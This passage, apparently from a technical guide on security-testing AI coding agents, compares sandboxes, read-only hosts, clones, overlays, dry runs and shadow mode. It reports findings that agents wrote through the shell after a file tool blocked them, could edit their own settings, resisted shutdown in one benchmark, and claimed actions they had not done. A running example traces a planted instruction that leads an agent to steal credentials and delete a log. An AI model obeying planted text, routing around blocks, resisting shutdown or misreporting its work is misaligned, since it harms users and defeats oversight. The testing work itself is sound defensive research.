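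Suppose the log folder on the developer's laptop is really a link to a drive she shares with her colleagues. The tester copies the project into a sandbox and creates an ordinary log folder there. The agent deletes the log, and the tester records the loss of one unimportant file. On the laptop, the same command would have deleted the team's only copy, so the tester has underestimated the damage.

Better guesses about what to rebuild help only to a limited extent. *AgentCanary* builds what its task authors thought of, and *Runtime Skill Audit* builds what a model infers from the skill. Neither starts from a particular person's computer, so either would find the linked folder only by luck. An assessor can do better by listing the real host's settings, extensions, links and connected services before building the sandbox. The list will probably be incomplete, because people forget what they have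 set up, so a clean result should come with a description of what was in the sandbox. Readers can then see which leaks and mistakes were possible in the test.

### The running example with a dummy credential

To test the developer's coding agent, the tester copies the project into a microVM, including the failing test, the log and the file with planted instructions. For each run, the tester creates a new fake cloud credential in the usual format and saves it where the cloud tools would look for it. If the agent reads the credential, its text still goes to the model's maker, but it gives no access to anything.

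With the network closed, the agent's attempt to send the credential fails. If the agent typed the command itself, the transcript will show the address and the file it tried to send. If it ran a script from the project, the transcript may show only the script's name and an error, and the tester can't be sure what would have left the machine. After the failure, the agent may also give up and never delete the log, or it may look for another way to send the file.

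A recording network lets the attempt appear to succeed. Inside the sandbox, the attacker's address leads to the tester's server, which stores whatever arrives and passes nothing on. If the dummy credential turns up in the stored data, the tester knows that it left the sandbox and can identify the command that sent it from the run's records. The agent receives a normal reply and can go on to the deletion, which removes a real but disposable file. A recording network takes more work to set up. Encrypted connections will fail unless the tester makes the sandbox trust the server's certificate, and a search for the credential has to allow for the agent encoding it before sending it.

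The recording network is therefore better for finding out how far the agent would go. A closed network is simpler and safer, and it is enough for testing only whether the agent tries to send anything.

The dummy credential doesn't open any account, so an agent that tries it before sending it will get an error unless the tester has also built a mock cloud service that accepts it. Without that service, the test can show that the agent would leak a key, but not what it would do with a working one.

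The agent may also need the network for its task, for example to download a software package it needs to fix the failing test. The tester can keep a copy of the package in the sandbox or allow connections to the site that provides it. METR's platform requires users to name each permitted site exactly and rejects patterns that would match more than one address. If a permitted site accepts uploads, the agent could send the credential there, and the recording server would never receive it.

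## What does read-only execution on the real host show, and what does it miss?

When the agent runs on the developer's own laptop, the tester doesn't have to guess what to copy into a sandbox. The laptop already has everything, including things the developer has forgotten about, such as a link to a shared drive. But the tester has to stop the agent from changing any of it, which takes more than one setting, and has to accept that the agent may read real secrets. The run also stops resembling ordinary use once the agent tries to write something and fails.

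### Inspecting an installation without running the agent

A tester can learn a good deal about an installed agent without starting it. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security add-on for the OpenClaw agent framework whose scan looks for network ports open to outsiders, files with loose permissions, missing authentication and passwords stored in plain text. The sample report scores one installation 83 out of 100 and flags a serious problem with OpenClaw's gateway, the process that receives messages and commands. The setting that should restrict the gateway to the local machine was vague, and some systems might interpret it differently.

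This scan only reads, but ClawKeeper also has a "hardening" step that writes. It can tighten the gateway setting, and it adds safety rules to an instruction file that OpenClaw loads on every run. An assessor who runs the hardening step first will test a different agent from the one the owner has been using.

A scan like this can show that the agent's account has permission to open a credential file, but the tester has to run the agent to find out whether it will follow a planted instruction to open the file. Liu and colleagues report that ClawKeeper as a whole handled 17 of 20 test cases involving misconfigurations and similar weaknesses. They ran every case on a clean installation of OpenClaw, so the result is weak evidence of how ClawKeeper would perform on a laptop that someone has used for years.

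Models can also do the inspecting. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study from June 2026, describes a project that used frontier models in cyber defence. The models worked mainly on publicly available government code, according to Leodex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K*. Work on that code needed no access to a live government machine, because anyone can download it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the models worked best as narrow components of a structured pipeline. The next phase will include closed-source environments, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

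AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes something closer to a test on a real host. In a two-week exercise, frontier models looked for misconfigurations in AISI's own cloud environment. But both projects used models to find flaws in other systems, and neither was designed to test whether the model itself would leak data or obey an attacker.

### Layers that can block changes

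To run the agent itself with writing disabled, the tester needs a mechanism that the agent can't get around. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply three old criteria for access-control mechanisms. The controlled program must not be able to bypass the mechanism or tamper with it, and the mechanism must be simple enough to verify. An instruction in the prompt such as "do not change anything" fails all three, because the model may ignore it, planted text may contradict it, and nobody can prove in advance how the model will respond.

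The mechanism therefore has to sit outside the model, and each of the usual ones covers only part of the problem:

| Layer | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools or commands | Actions that need a tool the tester has removed | Whatever the remaining tools can do |
| Operating-system rules | Local changes by the agent and the programs it starts, as far as the rules reach | Changes that another service makes at the agent's request |
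| Read-only mount | Writes to one file system through that mount | Other drives and remote services |
| Read-only cloud role or database account | Changes attempted with that role or account | Changes made with another credential |
| Network limits | Outgoing data and changes to remote systems | Local changes, and anything a permitted connection allows |

A list of permitted commands is the easiest of these to set up, but many ordinary commands can both read and write, depending on their arguments. The tester has to check what each permitted command can do and can't rely on its name.

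Operating-system rules apply to the shell as well as to the agent's file tool. Testers can run the agent under a separate user account that has no write permission, but that account may also be unable to read the developer's private files. The test then loses much of the context that the real host was supposed to provide. It is often better to keep the developer's account and have the operating system reject writes from the agent's process and any process it starts.

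A mount attaches a file system, such as a disk or a shared drive, to the computer's folder tree. If the tester makes the mount read-only for the agent, the operating system rejects every write through it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends read-only mounts for sensitive locations such as the folder that holds login keys. But the developer's log folder is on a shared drive, which is a separate file system, so making only the laptop's own disk read-only would leave the log unprotected. The tester has to find every attached drive before the run.

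The agent's own software also needs somewhere to write transcripts, settings and temporary files. The tester can give it a scratch folder and delete that folder afterwards.

A read-only cloud role limits the agent only while the agent uses that role. If the developer's usual credential is still in her home folder, the agent may find it and use it to change something in the cloud account. The tester could hide it, but the test is meant partly to find forgotten credentials. If the tester instead blocks the network connection to the cloud service, the agent can still find the credential but can't use it.

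The agent may also be able to make changes through another system. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent can start jobs in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases a company's code. The pipeline often has more authority than the agent, including permission to deploy software, so the agent can effectively write even if its own disk is read-only.

Network limits also protect outsiders from harm that a read-only disk would not prevent. In July 2026 AISI discovered that some agents it was testing with open internet access had taken potentially harmful action against real people and organisations.

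### A rule on one tool may not bind another

Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Every run used a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The model decided what to do in some runs, while in others a script issued the tool calls, which shows what the software allows regardless of the model's choices.

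Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in "bypass" mode, the most permissive setting, but a shell command in the same mode could write there. When the model was in control, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the attempt.

In bypass mode, the shell could write to that location under all three programs. This result doesn't apply to every mode, because Codex CLI's default mode uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel and Claude Code's asks for approval.

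Network rules had the same gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which computer they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal computer in both programs and in Codex CLI. With the model in control, Codex CLI's agent reached that computer in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's agent never tried, so its result is not evidence that the software would have stopped it.

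A tester can avoid this mistake by scripting a harmless forbidden action through each tool before the model takes over. Li and colleagues counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, and they checked the container itself instead of trusting the tool's output. The same checks would work on a real host, but if a block failed there, the action would affect a real system.

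Two other findings matter for anyone who relies on the agent's own settings to keep it read-only. In bypass mode, each agent could edit its own settings file, though the experiment did not check whether the program then adopted the change. The programs also did not keep the permission mode when they resumed an earlier session, so a tester who pauses a read-only run has to set the restriction again when resuming it.

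The experiments have too few repetitions to show how often agents will use a gap, though they are enough to show that one exists. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, using a 95% confidence interval.

### What the real host adds

The real host contains credentials in places where a tester might not think to put them. Wang and colleagues found that agents often protected well-known targets, such as the system's password file, but were worse at protecting secrets in home folders, environment variables and command history. KimiClaw, a commercial service built on OpenClaw, has a filter that blocks messages containing certain sensitive file names. A tester who plants a fake credential in the standard place may therefore be testing the agent where its defences are strongest. On a real laptop, the same agent might find a password that someone typed into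 a command months ago.

Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents, a program could read the environment variables of the same user's other programs, including any access keys stored there. A clean container has few such programs, while a developer's laptop may have dozens, many unrelated to the agent's task.

Notes and extensions left over from an agent's past use can also affect the run, even if the tester doesn't know about them. In scripted runs, text that an agent had written to a memory file became part of the model's input in the next session, and the programs load notes in the user-level file for every project. Someone who has used an agent for a year may have notes that weaken a safety rule or, in the worst case, came from an attacker. Installed extensions may also weaken a safety rule or come from an attacker.

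Read-only execution only partly tests file permissions. The agent's reads succeed or fail as they normally would, but the test blocks its writes even when the developer's account has permission to make them, so a failed deletion doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without the restriction. It makes sense to also inspect the host, where the tester can look up the file's normal permissions.

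Read-only execution on the real host isn't always possible. MaxClaw and ArkClaw, two of the six agents that Wang and colleagues tested, run in their vendors' clouds, and KimiClaw can too. A customer probably can't mount the vendor's disks read-only. When the agent runs on a laptop, the results apply only to that laptop, since a colleague's may hold different credentials and extensions.

### How much of an attack needs only reading?

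Wang and colleagues ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. They sorted the cases into 13 categories based on MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Four of the categories mostly involve gathering information:

- reconnaissance, such as looking up network settings
- discovery, such as listing accounts and running services
- credential access
- collection, such as searching files for sensitive data

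QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, carried out all 14 reconnaissance cases, 12 of 14 credential-access cases, 24 of 29 discovery cases and 6 of 11 collection cases. The table compares each product's total for these four categories with its total for the other nine.

| Agent | Information-gathering cases that succeeded, of 68 | Other cases that succeeded, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw | 56 (82%) | 57 (42%) |
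| AutoClaw | 46 (68%) | 56 (41%) |
| KimiClaw | 39 (57%) | 45 (33%) |
| ArkClaw | 35 (51%) | 26 (19%) |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 27 (40%) | 13 (9%) |
| MaxClaw | 23 (34%) | 10 (7%) |

Every agent succeeded at a higher rate in information-gathering cases than in the other cases. QClaw also succeeded in 12 of 15 cases that involved sending data out, which requires a network connection but usually no change to a local file. Those 12 attacks and the 56 in the table might still work on a host with a read-only disk and an open network. Together they make up 68 of QClaw's 113 successful attacks, or 60%. QClaw succeeded in only 2 of 15 cases that involved damaging or disrupting the system.

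These shares are rough because the categories don't cleanly separate reading from writing. Collection can include packing files into an archive, which needs writable space, while some successes under "privilege escalation" consisted only of listing the administrator commands the user was allowed to run.

Many of the successes would also be harmless on their own. Displaying the machine's network address counts as successful reconnaissance, although administrators ask for that information every day. A high success rate for reconnaissance is therefore much less alarming than QClaw's 12 of 14 for credential access. The products also used different models, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the software around the models. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenClaw from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi-K2.5, its credential-access successes rose from 0 to 4 of 14.

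The evaluation doesn't state what machines the tests ran on or whether the credentials were real. Some of the recorded commands refer to folders with names like "test-files" and "test-logs", so at least some of the material was probably prepared for the test. The results therefore can't show how these agents behave on a read-only host. They suggest that such a test could observe a large part of many attacks, and that blocking writes alone wouldn't prevent that part.

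### Reading can do harm

The secrets on a real host are valid. If the model runs on its maker's servers, any secret the agent reads will be sent to the maker, and the tester can't block that connection without stopping the agent. Running a model on the tester's own hardware would avoid the problem, but it would often be a different model from the one people use.

Agents differ in how they handle a secret they have been asked to read. In tests by Li and colleagues, Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent always masked it before printing, although the model was the same. Masking keeps a secret from the model's provider only if it happens before the tool's output goes back to the model. If the model masks the secret in its final answer, the provider has already received the original.

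Copies can also stay on the host. In all 15 runs, content that the agents fetched was still in the session transcript after the task, and deleting a note from a memory file didn't delete the copy in the transcript. A tester who shares the transcripts with a colleague, or with another model for grading, may also share working credentials. After the test, the safest course is to replace every credential that appears in the transcripts.

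Read-only execution on the real host may expose other people's data to the tester. Goel describes a company assistant that uses the company's credentials and can therefore fetch documents that the person asking is not allowed to see. A read-only test of that assistant could show the tester confidential documents even without an attacker. Limiting the credential to the tester's own permissions would prevent this, but the test would then no longer show whether the assistant's usual access is too broad.

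Some requests that look like reads also change something. Opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time login. Taking a message from a queue may remove it, so the program waiting for it never receives it. A database query can call a stored function that changes data with its owner's permissions, if the database administrator has allowed that. Agents may do any of these while exploring the host, and a rule that blocks only file writes won't stop them.

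Reading also uses the host's resources. A badly written query can make a live database search millions of records while customers wait, and an agent that gets no answer may send the query again. Limits on running time and the number of requests reduce this risk, but they can also make the agent's work fail.

### What happens after a refused write

Suppose an agent would normally take ten steps, and the fourth is to edit a file. On a read-only host, its first three steps can be the same as in an unrestricted run. At the fourth it receives an error, and every later decision takes that error into account. The original sequence is truncated there, and the tester sees how the agent copes with a blocked edit instead of what it would have done after a successful one.

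Blocking writes can hide failures that happen only after a write succeeds. In a hypothetical set of 100 unrestricted runs, an agent sends out a credential before its first write in 30 runs and only after a successful write in another 20. A read-only test with a recording network could catch the first 30 but would miss most of the other 20, because the agent would rarely reach the point of sending the credential. The tester might report a leak rate of about 30% when the true rate is 50%.

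Truncation can also create failures. An agent whose edit fails may look for another way to make it, as Gemini CLI's agent did in four of five runs. A tester might record this as an attempt to get around a security rule. It may be one, but on an unrestricted host the first edit would have worked and the agent would have had no reason to try another way. The wording of the refusal can also matter. In one test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's automatic permission monitor wrongly refused a harmless action, with a message that the agent could try another tool. An agent that follows such advice isn't necessarily trying to escape its limits.

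Some attacks depend on writing from the start. A multi-session attack like those in *AgentCanary* can't begin if it relies on a memory file that the agent can't write to.

The tester should record when the first refused write happened and report what came before it separately from what came after. The earlier steps are evidence about how the agent behaves on its real host, though they too may differ if the agent has noticed the restriction. The later steps are better evidence about how it reacts to errors. For an agent whose job is to review code or summarise logs, the first refused write may never come, and truncation matters little. A coding agent may reach it within a minute. (Shadow mode, dry runs and temporary overlays deal with the refused write in other ways.)

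### The running example on the developer's laptop

The tester gives the coding agent a read-only view of the laptop's disk and of the shared drive, plus a scratch folder for temporary files. The only network connection allowed is to the model's maker. The developer then asks the agent to fix the failing test.

Suppose the planted instructions are in the file that contains the failing test. The agent opens the file before it tries to write anything, and follows them. In the home folder it finds two cloud credentials, the current one and one from an old project that the developer thought she had deleted. A sandbox would probably have contained only one. Both credentials go to the model's maker as part of the tool's output. The network limit stops the agent from sending them to the attacker, and the read-only view of the shared drive stops it from deleting the log.

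The tester now knows that this agent will read both credentials and try to send them, and that the log folder leads to the shared drive. The refused deletion doesn't show whether the developer's account could normally delete the log, so the tester checks the permissions on the shared drive and finds that the account could. The developer has to replace both credentials.

Suppose the planted instructions are in the project's changelog, which the agent opens only after a successful fix, to describe what it changed. In an unrestricted run, the agent edits the code, sees the tests pass, opens the changelog and obeys the instructions. On the read-only host, its edit fails, so it tells the developer which line to change and stops. The tester could repeat this run fifty times without seeing a failure, because the agent never opens the changelog.

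## Can a test get the real host's context without acting on the real host?

On a read-only host, the first blocked write changes the rest of the run. Several designs avoid this by redirecting writes to a harmless location or recording them without carrying them out, while keeping some of the real machine's context.

| Design | What the tester copies | What stays real | What happens to a write |
|---|---|---|---|
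| Staging copy | The production system's software and settings | Any outside service it still connects to | It succeeds on the copy |
| Disposable clone | The host's files, sometimes with its running programs | Remote services | It succeeds on the clone, which the tester later deletes |
| Copy-on-write overlay | Only the files that the agent changes | Files the agent reads, running services, the network | It goes to a throwaway layer |
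| Dry run | Nothing | Whatever the agent reads | The tool reports what it would have done |
| Shadow mode | The incoming requests or messages | Those inputs, and whatever the agent reads | The tester blocks or only records it |

### Staging copies and clones

Many companies already keep a staging copy for trying out new releases, and AISI used its own staging platform for the cloud exercise described earlier. An agent can write to the copy freely and see real consequences. For example, if it changes a setting that another service in the copy depends on, that service breaks.

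Staging copies tend to drift from production. Someone may loosen a permission in production during an emergency but not on the copy, so a test on the copy will miss it. A copy can also keep a connection to a real system that nobody remembered to change. If its settings still name the company's real mail server, the agent's test emails will reach real customers.

A developer's laptop has no staging copy, but a tester can clone it. A disk snapshot captures forgotten credentials and odd links between folders, but not running programs. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) clones a live desktop, including program memory, open windows and browser sessions. It pauses the original just long enough to record its state. The original and the clone then share memory and files until one of them changes something. With 16 clones running at once, creating a clone took about 10 seconds, compared with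 more than 50 seconds using CRIU, a standard tool for saving and restoring running programs.

TClone needs a modified Linux kernel, and the desktop must already be running inside one of its containers. A tester therefore can't use it on a developer's existing Mac.

TClone closes connections to outside services when it makes the clone, because a remote server can't sensibly treat two machines as one. But the clone can reconnect, and it has the browser's login cookies. Any form it submits goes to the real service, and TClone can't undo an email or a payment. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the clone's network or requiring approval for such actions.

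Docker's sandboxes for coding agents have a clone mode that mounts only the developer's code repository, read-only, and gives the agent a private clone inside a microVM. The agent can edit the clone and run the project's tests without changing the original. It can't browse the rest of the laptop, so a security test run this way includes the real project but not, for example, a forgotten credential in the home folder.

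Some connections to the host remain. Permitted network destinations are real, and local tool servers that the developer has registered run on the host with the host's permissions. Docker can also forward requests to the program that holds the developer's login keys. The agent never sees the keys but can request signatures made with them, so it might be able to push code to a real server in the developer's name if the network rules allow it. The folder of shared add-ons also needs checking, because Docker's documentation describes its default as read-only in one place and read-write in another.

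### Copy-on-write overlays

With an overlay, the agent can read the host's real files, and the tester doesn't have to copy the machine in advance. When the agent first changes a file, the overlay makes a private copy and applies the change there. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) uses this method to let several runs share all the files that none of them has modified. If the agent deletes a file, the overlay hides it from the agent and leaves the original in place. The agent sees a consistent disk that includes its own changes, which the tester discards afterwards.

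*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, an overlay for coding agents. For each path the agent has altered, YoloFS keeps a note that points to a changed copy, to an original file elsewhere on the disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted the file. It also logs every change. At the end of a session, the user sees what the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes to the real files. The agent can't make that decision. In a security test, the log lists what the agent would have done to the machine.

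The overlay has to cover more than the project folder. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the location of the harm was known, 42% involved harm outside the project. Like read-only mounts, the overlay must also cover attached drives, such as the one that holds the developer's log.

In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for review. These agents could see a list of file changes after each command and could return to an earlier state, which ordinary agents usually can't do. A tester should hide both features from the agent, or the agent may look more careful than it would be in normal use.

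An overlay protects only files. A database already running on the host writes to files outside the overlay, so an agent that sends it a delete command deletes a real record. The agent may also be able to stop a running program. Cloning the whole machine handles these cases better.

### Undoing changes after they happen

The agent can also change the files directly if the tester can restore them. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats each command like a database transaction. The system blocks commands listed as destructive, runs known read-only commands normally, and copies the working folder before running any other command. If that command ends with an error code, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

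It restored the folder in all 20 attempts where Yan caused a failure. Installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because of the time to copy a 250 MB folder. Yan calls this a 14.5% overhead, but those timings give about 39%.

Error codes don't reliably indicate harm. Yan's system recovers from failed commands, as designed, but if a command deletes the wrong log and finishes normally, the system counts it as a success and keeps the deletion. A security tester needs to keep the first copy until the end of the run and restore it whether or not anything reported an error.

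In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let agents act on a real operating system and repaired it after each test. They ran OpenClaw on Ubuntu Linux and gave it 117 harmful requests, such as adding a login key for an outsider or sending a secret token to an unknown mailbox. Six disguised versions of each request brought the total to 819 test cases. Some disguises claimed that the session was an authorised exercise, while others put the instructions in an add-on, a file or a web page.

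Each case comes with commands for preparing the machine and for undoing the expected damage. A "Recoverer" agent runs the preparation commands, and a simulated user then makes the request and answers the agent's questions. A "Verifier" agent then inspects the machine, for example by checking whether the firewall is still on. One judge decides from this evidence whether the harmful action took place. A second judge sees only the request and the agent's final reply, and decides whether the agent said it had carried out the action. Finally, the Recoverer runs the undo commands. GPT-4o controls all of these helpers.

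The table gives the results for the 117 undisguised requests, averaged over three runs.

| Model in OpenClaw | Action happened | Happened, but the reply didn't confirm it | Reply claimed it, but it didn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
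| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The first column of results includes some requests that a machine's owner might legitimately make, such as stopping the remote-login service, so the percentages don't show how often the agents did something indefensible.

The replies and the actions disagreed in 8.0% to 10.0% of cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the cases in the middle column (2.9% to 4.8%) as agents that acted and then refused in words. But the second judge was also told to give the same label to agents that agreed without confirming that they had finished, so some of these agents may have done what they were asked and reported it badly.

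Judging errors could also account for part of the disagreement. People checked 351 cases and found that the judge of actions was wrong in 2.0% and the judge of replies in 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first figure is too small to explain the mismatch, but an error by either judge can create a mismatch. The two error rates add up to about 6%, compared with a measured mismatch of 8% to 10%. The example transcripts suggest that the problem exists, but its size is uncertain.

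The Recoverer's commands failed in 2.8% of the checked cases, either before or after the test. They also have a more basic weakness, which is that they undo only the damage the case's author expected. If an agent told to stop a service also deletes its settings file, the undo commands may restart the service without restoring the file, and the next test begins on a damaged machine. Restoring a full snapshot would bring back both the service and the file.

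Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence add-on that makes the agent state an action's concrete effect, and whether it is harmful, before acting. The share of harmful actions carried out fell from 71.5% to 18.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 40.6% to 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the requests in this experiment were meant to be harmful, so it is unclear how often the add-on would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

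### Dry runs and simulated success

Some tools can report what they would do without doing it. Git, for instance, can list what a push would send to a server. A tester can add such a mode to other tools by putting a small program between the agent and the tool.

A tool that truthfully reports that it hasn't carried out an action may confuse the agent. For example, if the agent tries to delete a log, the tool may reply that it "would delete 1 file", but the log will still be there when the agent lists the folder. The agent may then try again or conclude that it is in a test. The tester can make the tool report success instead, but the test setup must then record the deletion and hide the log from later commands. The simulated tools that Jia and colleagues used keep such a record. In their building-permit scenario, the tool reports that the permit has moved to final closeout and updates the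 stored state, so the permit would appear closed in any later step.

A simulated success is harder to maintain when the agent's other tools are real. Suppose the agent pushes its fix to the company's server and the tester's program reports that the push worked. The agent then opens the real build page and sees no new build. It may report a broken build system or push again, which it wouldn't have done after a real push. The tester can also simulate success where the real action would have failed. If a payment tool reports a successful transfer from an empty account, everything the agent does next follows from an event that couldn't have happened. Testers should therefore mark the first simulated success in the record, as they would mark the first refused write on a read-only host.

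*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines an overlay with something close to a dry run. Local changes go to a temporary copy, while messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole task before it applies the changes or sends anything. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the message derives from a file that contains the key. Cordon records which earlier results each action used, so it can detect this connection even if the summary has changed the wording.

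Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, and it stopped all 45 before anything took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, but the researchers built these themselves, so the real products might do better. Cordon is meant to protect agents in everyday use, but a tester could use the same arrangement and never release what is in the outbox.

None of these systems can take back something that has already left the machine. Yan points out that restoring a folder doesn't un-send a web request, and that if an agent has rented a cloud server, the system would have to ask the cloud provider to shut it down. Restoring only the local files can make matters worse. If the agent saved the server's name in a file, the rollback deletes the name while the server keeps running and costing money. An email can't be reversed at all once someone has read it.

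### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a person or an existing system keeps doing the work while the agent receives the same inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method for automatic controllers, where the new controller logs what it would have done while the old one keeps running the system. It places this step after simulation and replay and before a limited release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for high-risk uses on clinical and research platforms, where the model's outputs are recorded but not acted on at first.

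Real inputs contain things that test authors don't think of. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a working agent system for made-up content. It raised no false alarms on four harmless cases in offline tests, but on its first day in shadow mode it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed.

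Unlike a monitor, which only has to give a verdict, an agent needs to see the results of its actions. If a shadow agent drafts a reply to a customer while an employee sends a different one, the customer's next message answers the employee, so the tester never learns how the customer would have responded to the agent. Shadow mode therefore works well for the first decision on each input but less well for long tasks. Replaying old production conversations, as OpenAI did, has the same limitation.

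Attacks may also be too rare to appear during the trial. If one email in 10,000 contained planted instructions, a trial with 2,000 emails would have an 82% chance of including none. The tester can add such emails to the agent's copy of the inbox without showing them to the employee.

### Secrets and personal data in the copy

A faithful clone contains the same passwords, private messages and customer records as the original. Huang and colleagues argue that a clone shouldn't inherit all of the user's access, since a task in a browser or text editor rarely needs login keys or unrelated projects. They record which files and system functions an application uses when a person operates it, and limit the agent to roughly those. This is sensible for everyday work, but a security test often has to include files the task doesn't need, because the tester wants to know whether the agent will look for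 them.

The tester can swap the real secrets for dummy ones, like the credential in the full sandbox. If the same key appears in a settings file and in the command history, both copies should get the same replacement. Personal data should also be replaced consistently. A customer called Maria should get the same invented name in every table, or the agent may run into errors that don't exist on the real system.

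The tester can replace only the secrets that a search finds, and a search is most likely to miss the forgotten credentials that make a clone more informative than a hand-built sandbox. The tester should therefore protect the clone as carefully as the original, block its access to real services and delete it after the test. In an overlay, the agent reads the original files unless the tester has already put replacements in the throwaway layer.

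### The running example in an overlay

The developer's agent runs on her laptop again, this time with an overlay covering both the laptop's disk and the shared drive. The agent can connect to the model provider, and a recording server answers all its other network requests. The planted instructions are in the changelog, which the agent never reached on the read-only host.

This time the agent's edit goes to the throwaway layer, and the agent sees the tests pass. It opens the changelog to describe the fix, finds the instructions and obeys them. It reads both cloud credentials in the home folder and sends them to the outside address, where the recording server stores them and replies normally. Then it deletes the log. When the agent lists the log folder, the file is gone, but the developer's colleagues can still open it on the shared drive.

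If the overlay applies the usual file permissions, the successful deletion also saves the tester from having to look them up separately.

The tester now has a complete attack that fifty read-only runs could have missed. The developer still has to replace both credentials, as after the read-only run. If the instructions had told the agent to use a credential to delete a cloud backup, the overlay would not have protected the backup, but the recording server would have stopped the request from reaching the cloud. If the server had replied that the deletion worked, the agent would have carried on as though the backup were gone.

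## How much does the environment change the result?

A test environment that lacks part of the real host can mislead an assessor in two ways. It hides flaws that depend on the missing part, such as a log folder that is really a link to a shared drive. The agent may also notice that its surroundings look artificial and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Adding the missing files and services helps reveal the hidden flaws, but the agent may still recognise the test even when it has every file it needs.

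*Your Agent, Their Asset* tests OpenClaw for hidden flaws in what an agent stores between sessions, using 88 attack cases on four models. OpenClaw has full access to its owner's machine and connects to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. The paper's abstract claims that existing sandboxed evaluations fail to capture this attack surface. That is surely true of an empty sandbox, but a tester can add some of this context to one. *AgentCanary*, for example, plants rules in an agent's memory inside a container.

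### Do more realistic benchmarks find more failures?

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and concluded that those with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. Their main evidence is a comparison between OpenAgentSafety and ToolEmu. OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real shell, browser and messaging service inside containers, and agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its "safety-vulnerable" tasks, even with harmless requests. In ToolEmu, the safest agent had a failure rate of 23.9%.

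The safest agent's rate is probably best compared with the bottom of the other range. The two figures can't show that moving a test from an emulator to a container would at least double the failures, because the environment isn't the only difference between them. The ToolEmu agents date from 2023 and the OpenAgentSafety results from 2026. The tasks also differ. For scoring, ToolEmu relies on a language model as judge, while OpenAgentSafety combines a judge with fixed rules.

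Other figures in the same survey don't rise neatly with fidelity:

| Benchmark | Environment, according to the survey | What counts as a failure | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | Emulated | Risky tool use after an unclear request | 23.9% for the safest agent |
| AgentLAB | Sandboxed | A long-running attack succeeds | About 70% for GPT-5.1 |
| Shutdown Resistance | Sandboxed | The model resists being switched off | 97% for Grok 4 |
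| ODCV-Bench | Containers | The agent breaks a rule to meet a target | 12% to 67%, depending on the model |
| OpenAgentSafety | Containers | Unsafe behaviour after a harmless request | 50% to 86% |
| WASP | Live | A prompt injection succeeds at least partly | Up to 86% |

On ODCV-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 12% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 67%, although both were tested with the same tasks, containers and judges. Here the choice of model mattered more than the supposed effect of the environment's fidelity.

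Li and colleagues also cite WASP's phrase "security by incompetence", meaning that an agent may look safe because it lacks the skill to complete an attack. They argue that unrealistic tests will therefore look more and more optimistic as agents improve. But WASP found security by incompetence in the environment that Li and colleagues class as the most realistic. A realistic environment can add to the effect by making an attack harder to complete, because a real web page is messier than a tool that returns a few lines of text.

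### Are the realistic benchmarks as realistic as their labels?

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, two of which test prompt injection. On InjecAgent, which they class as sandboxed, ten of the models never obeyed the planted instructions, while Grok 4.20 obeyed in 2% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 42%. On AgentDojo, which they class as running in containers, the same 12 models obeyed in 40% to 100% of cases. Because the models and the type of attack were held constant, this looks like much better evidence that the environment's fidelity matters.

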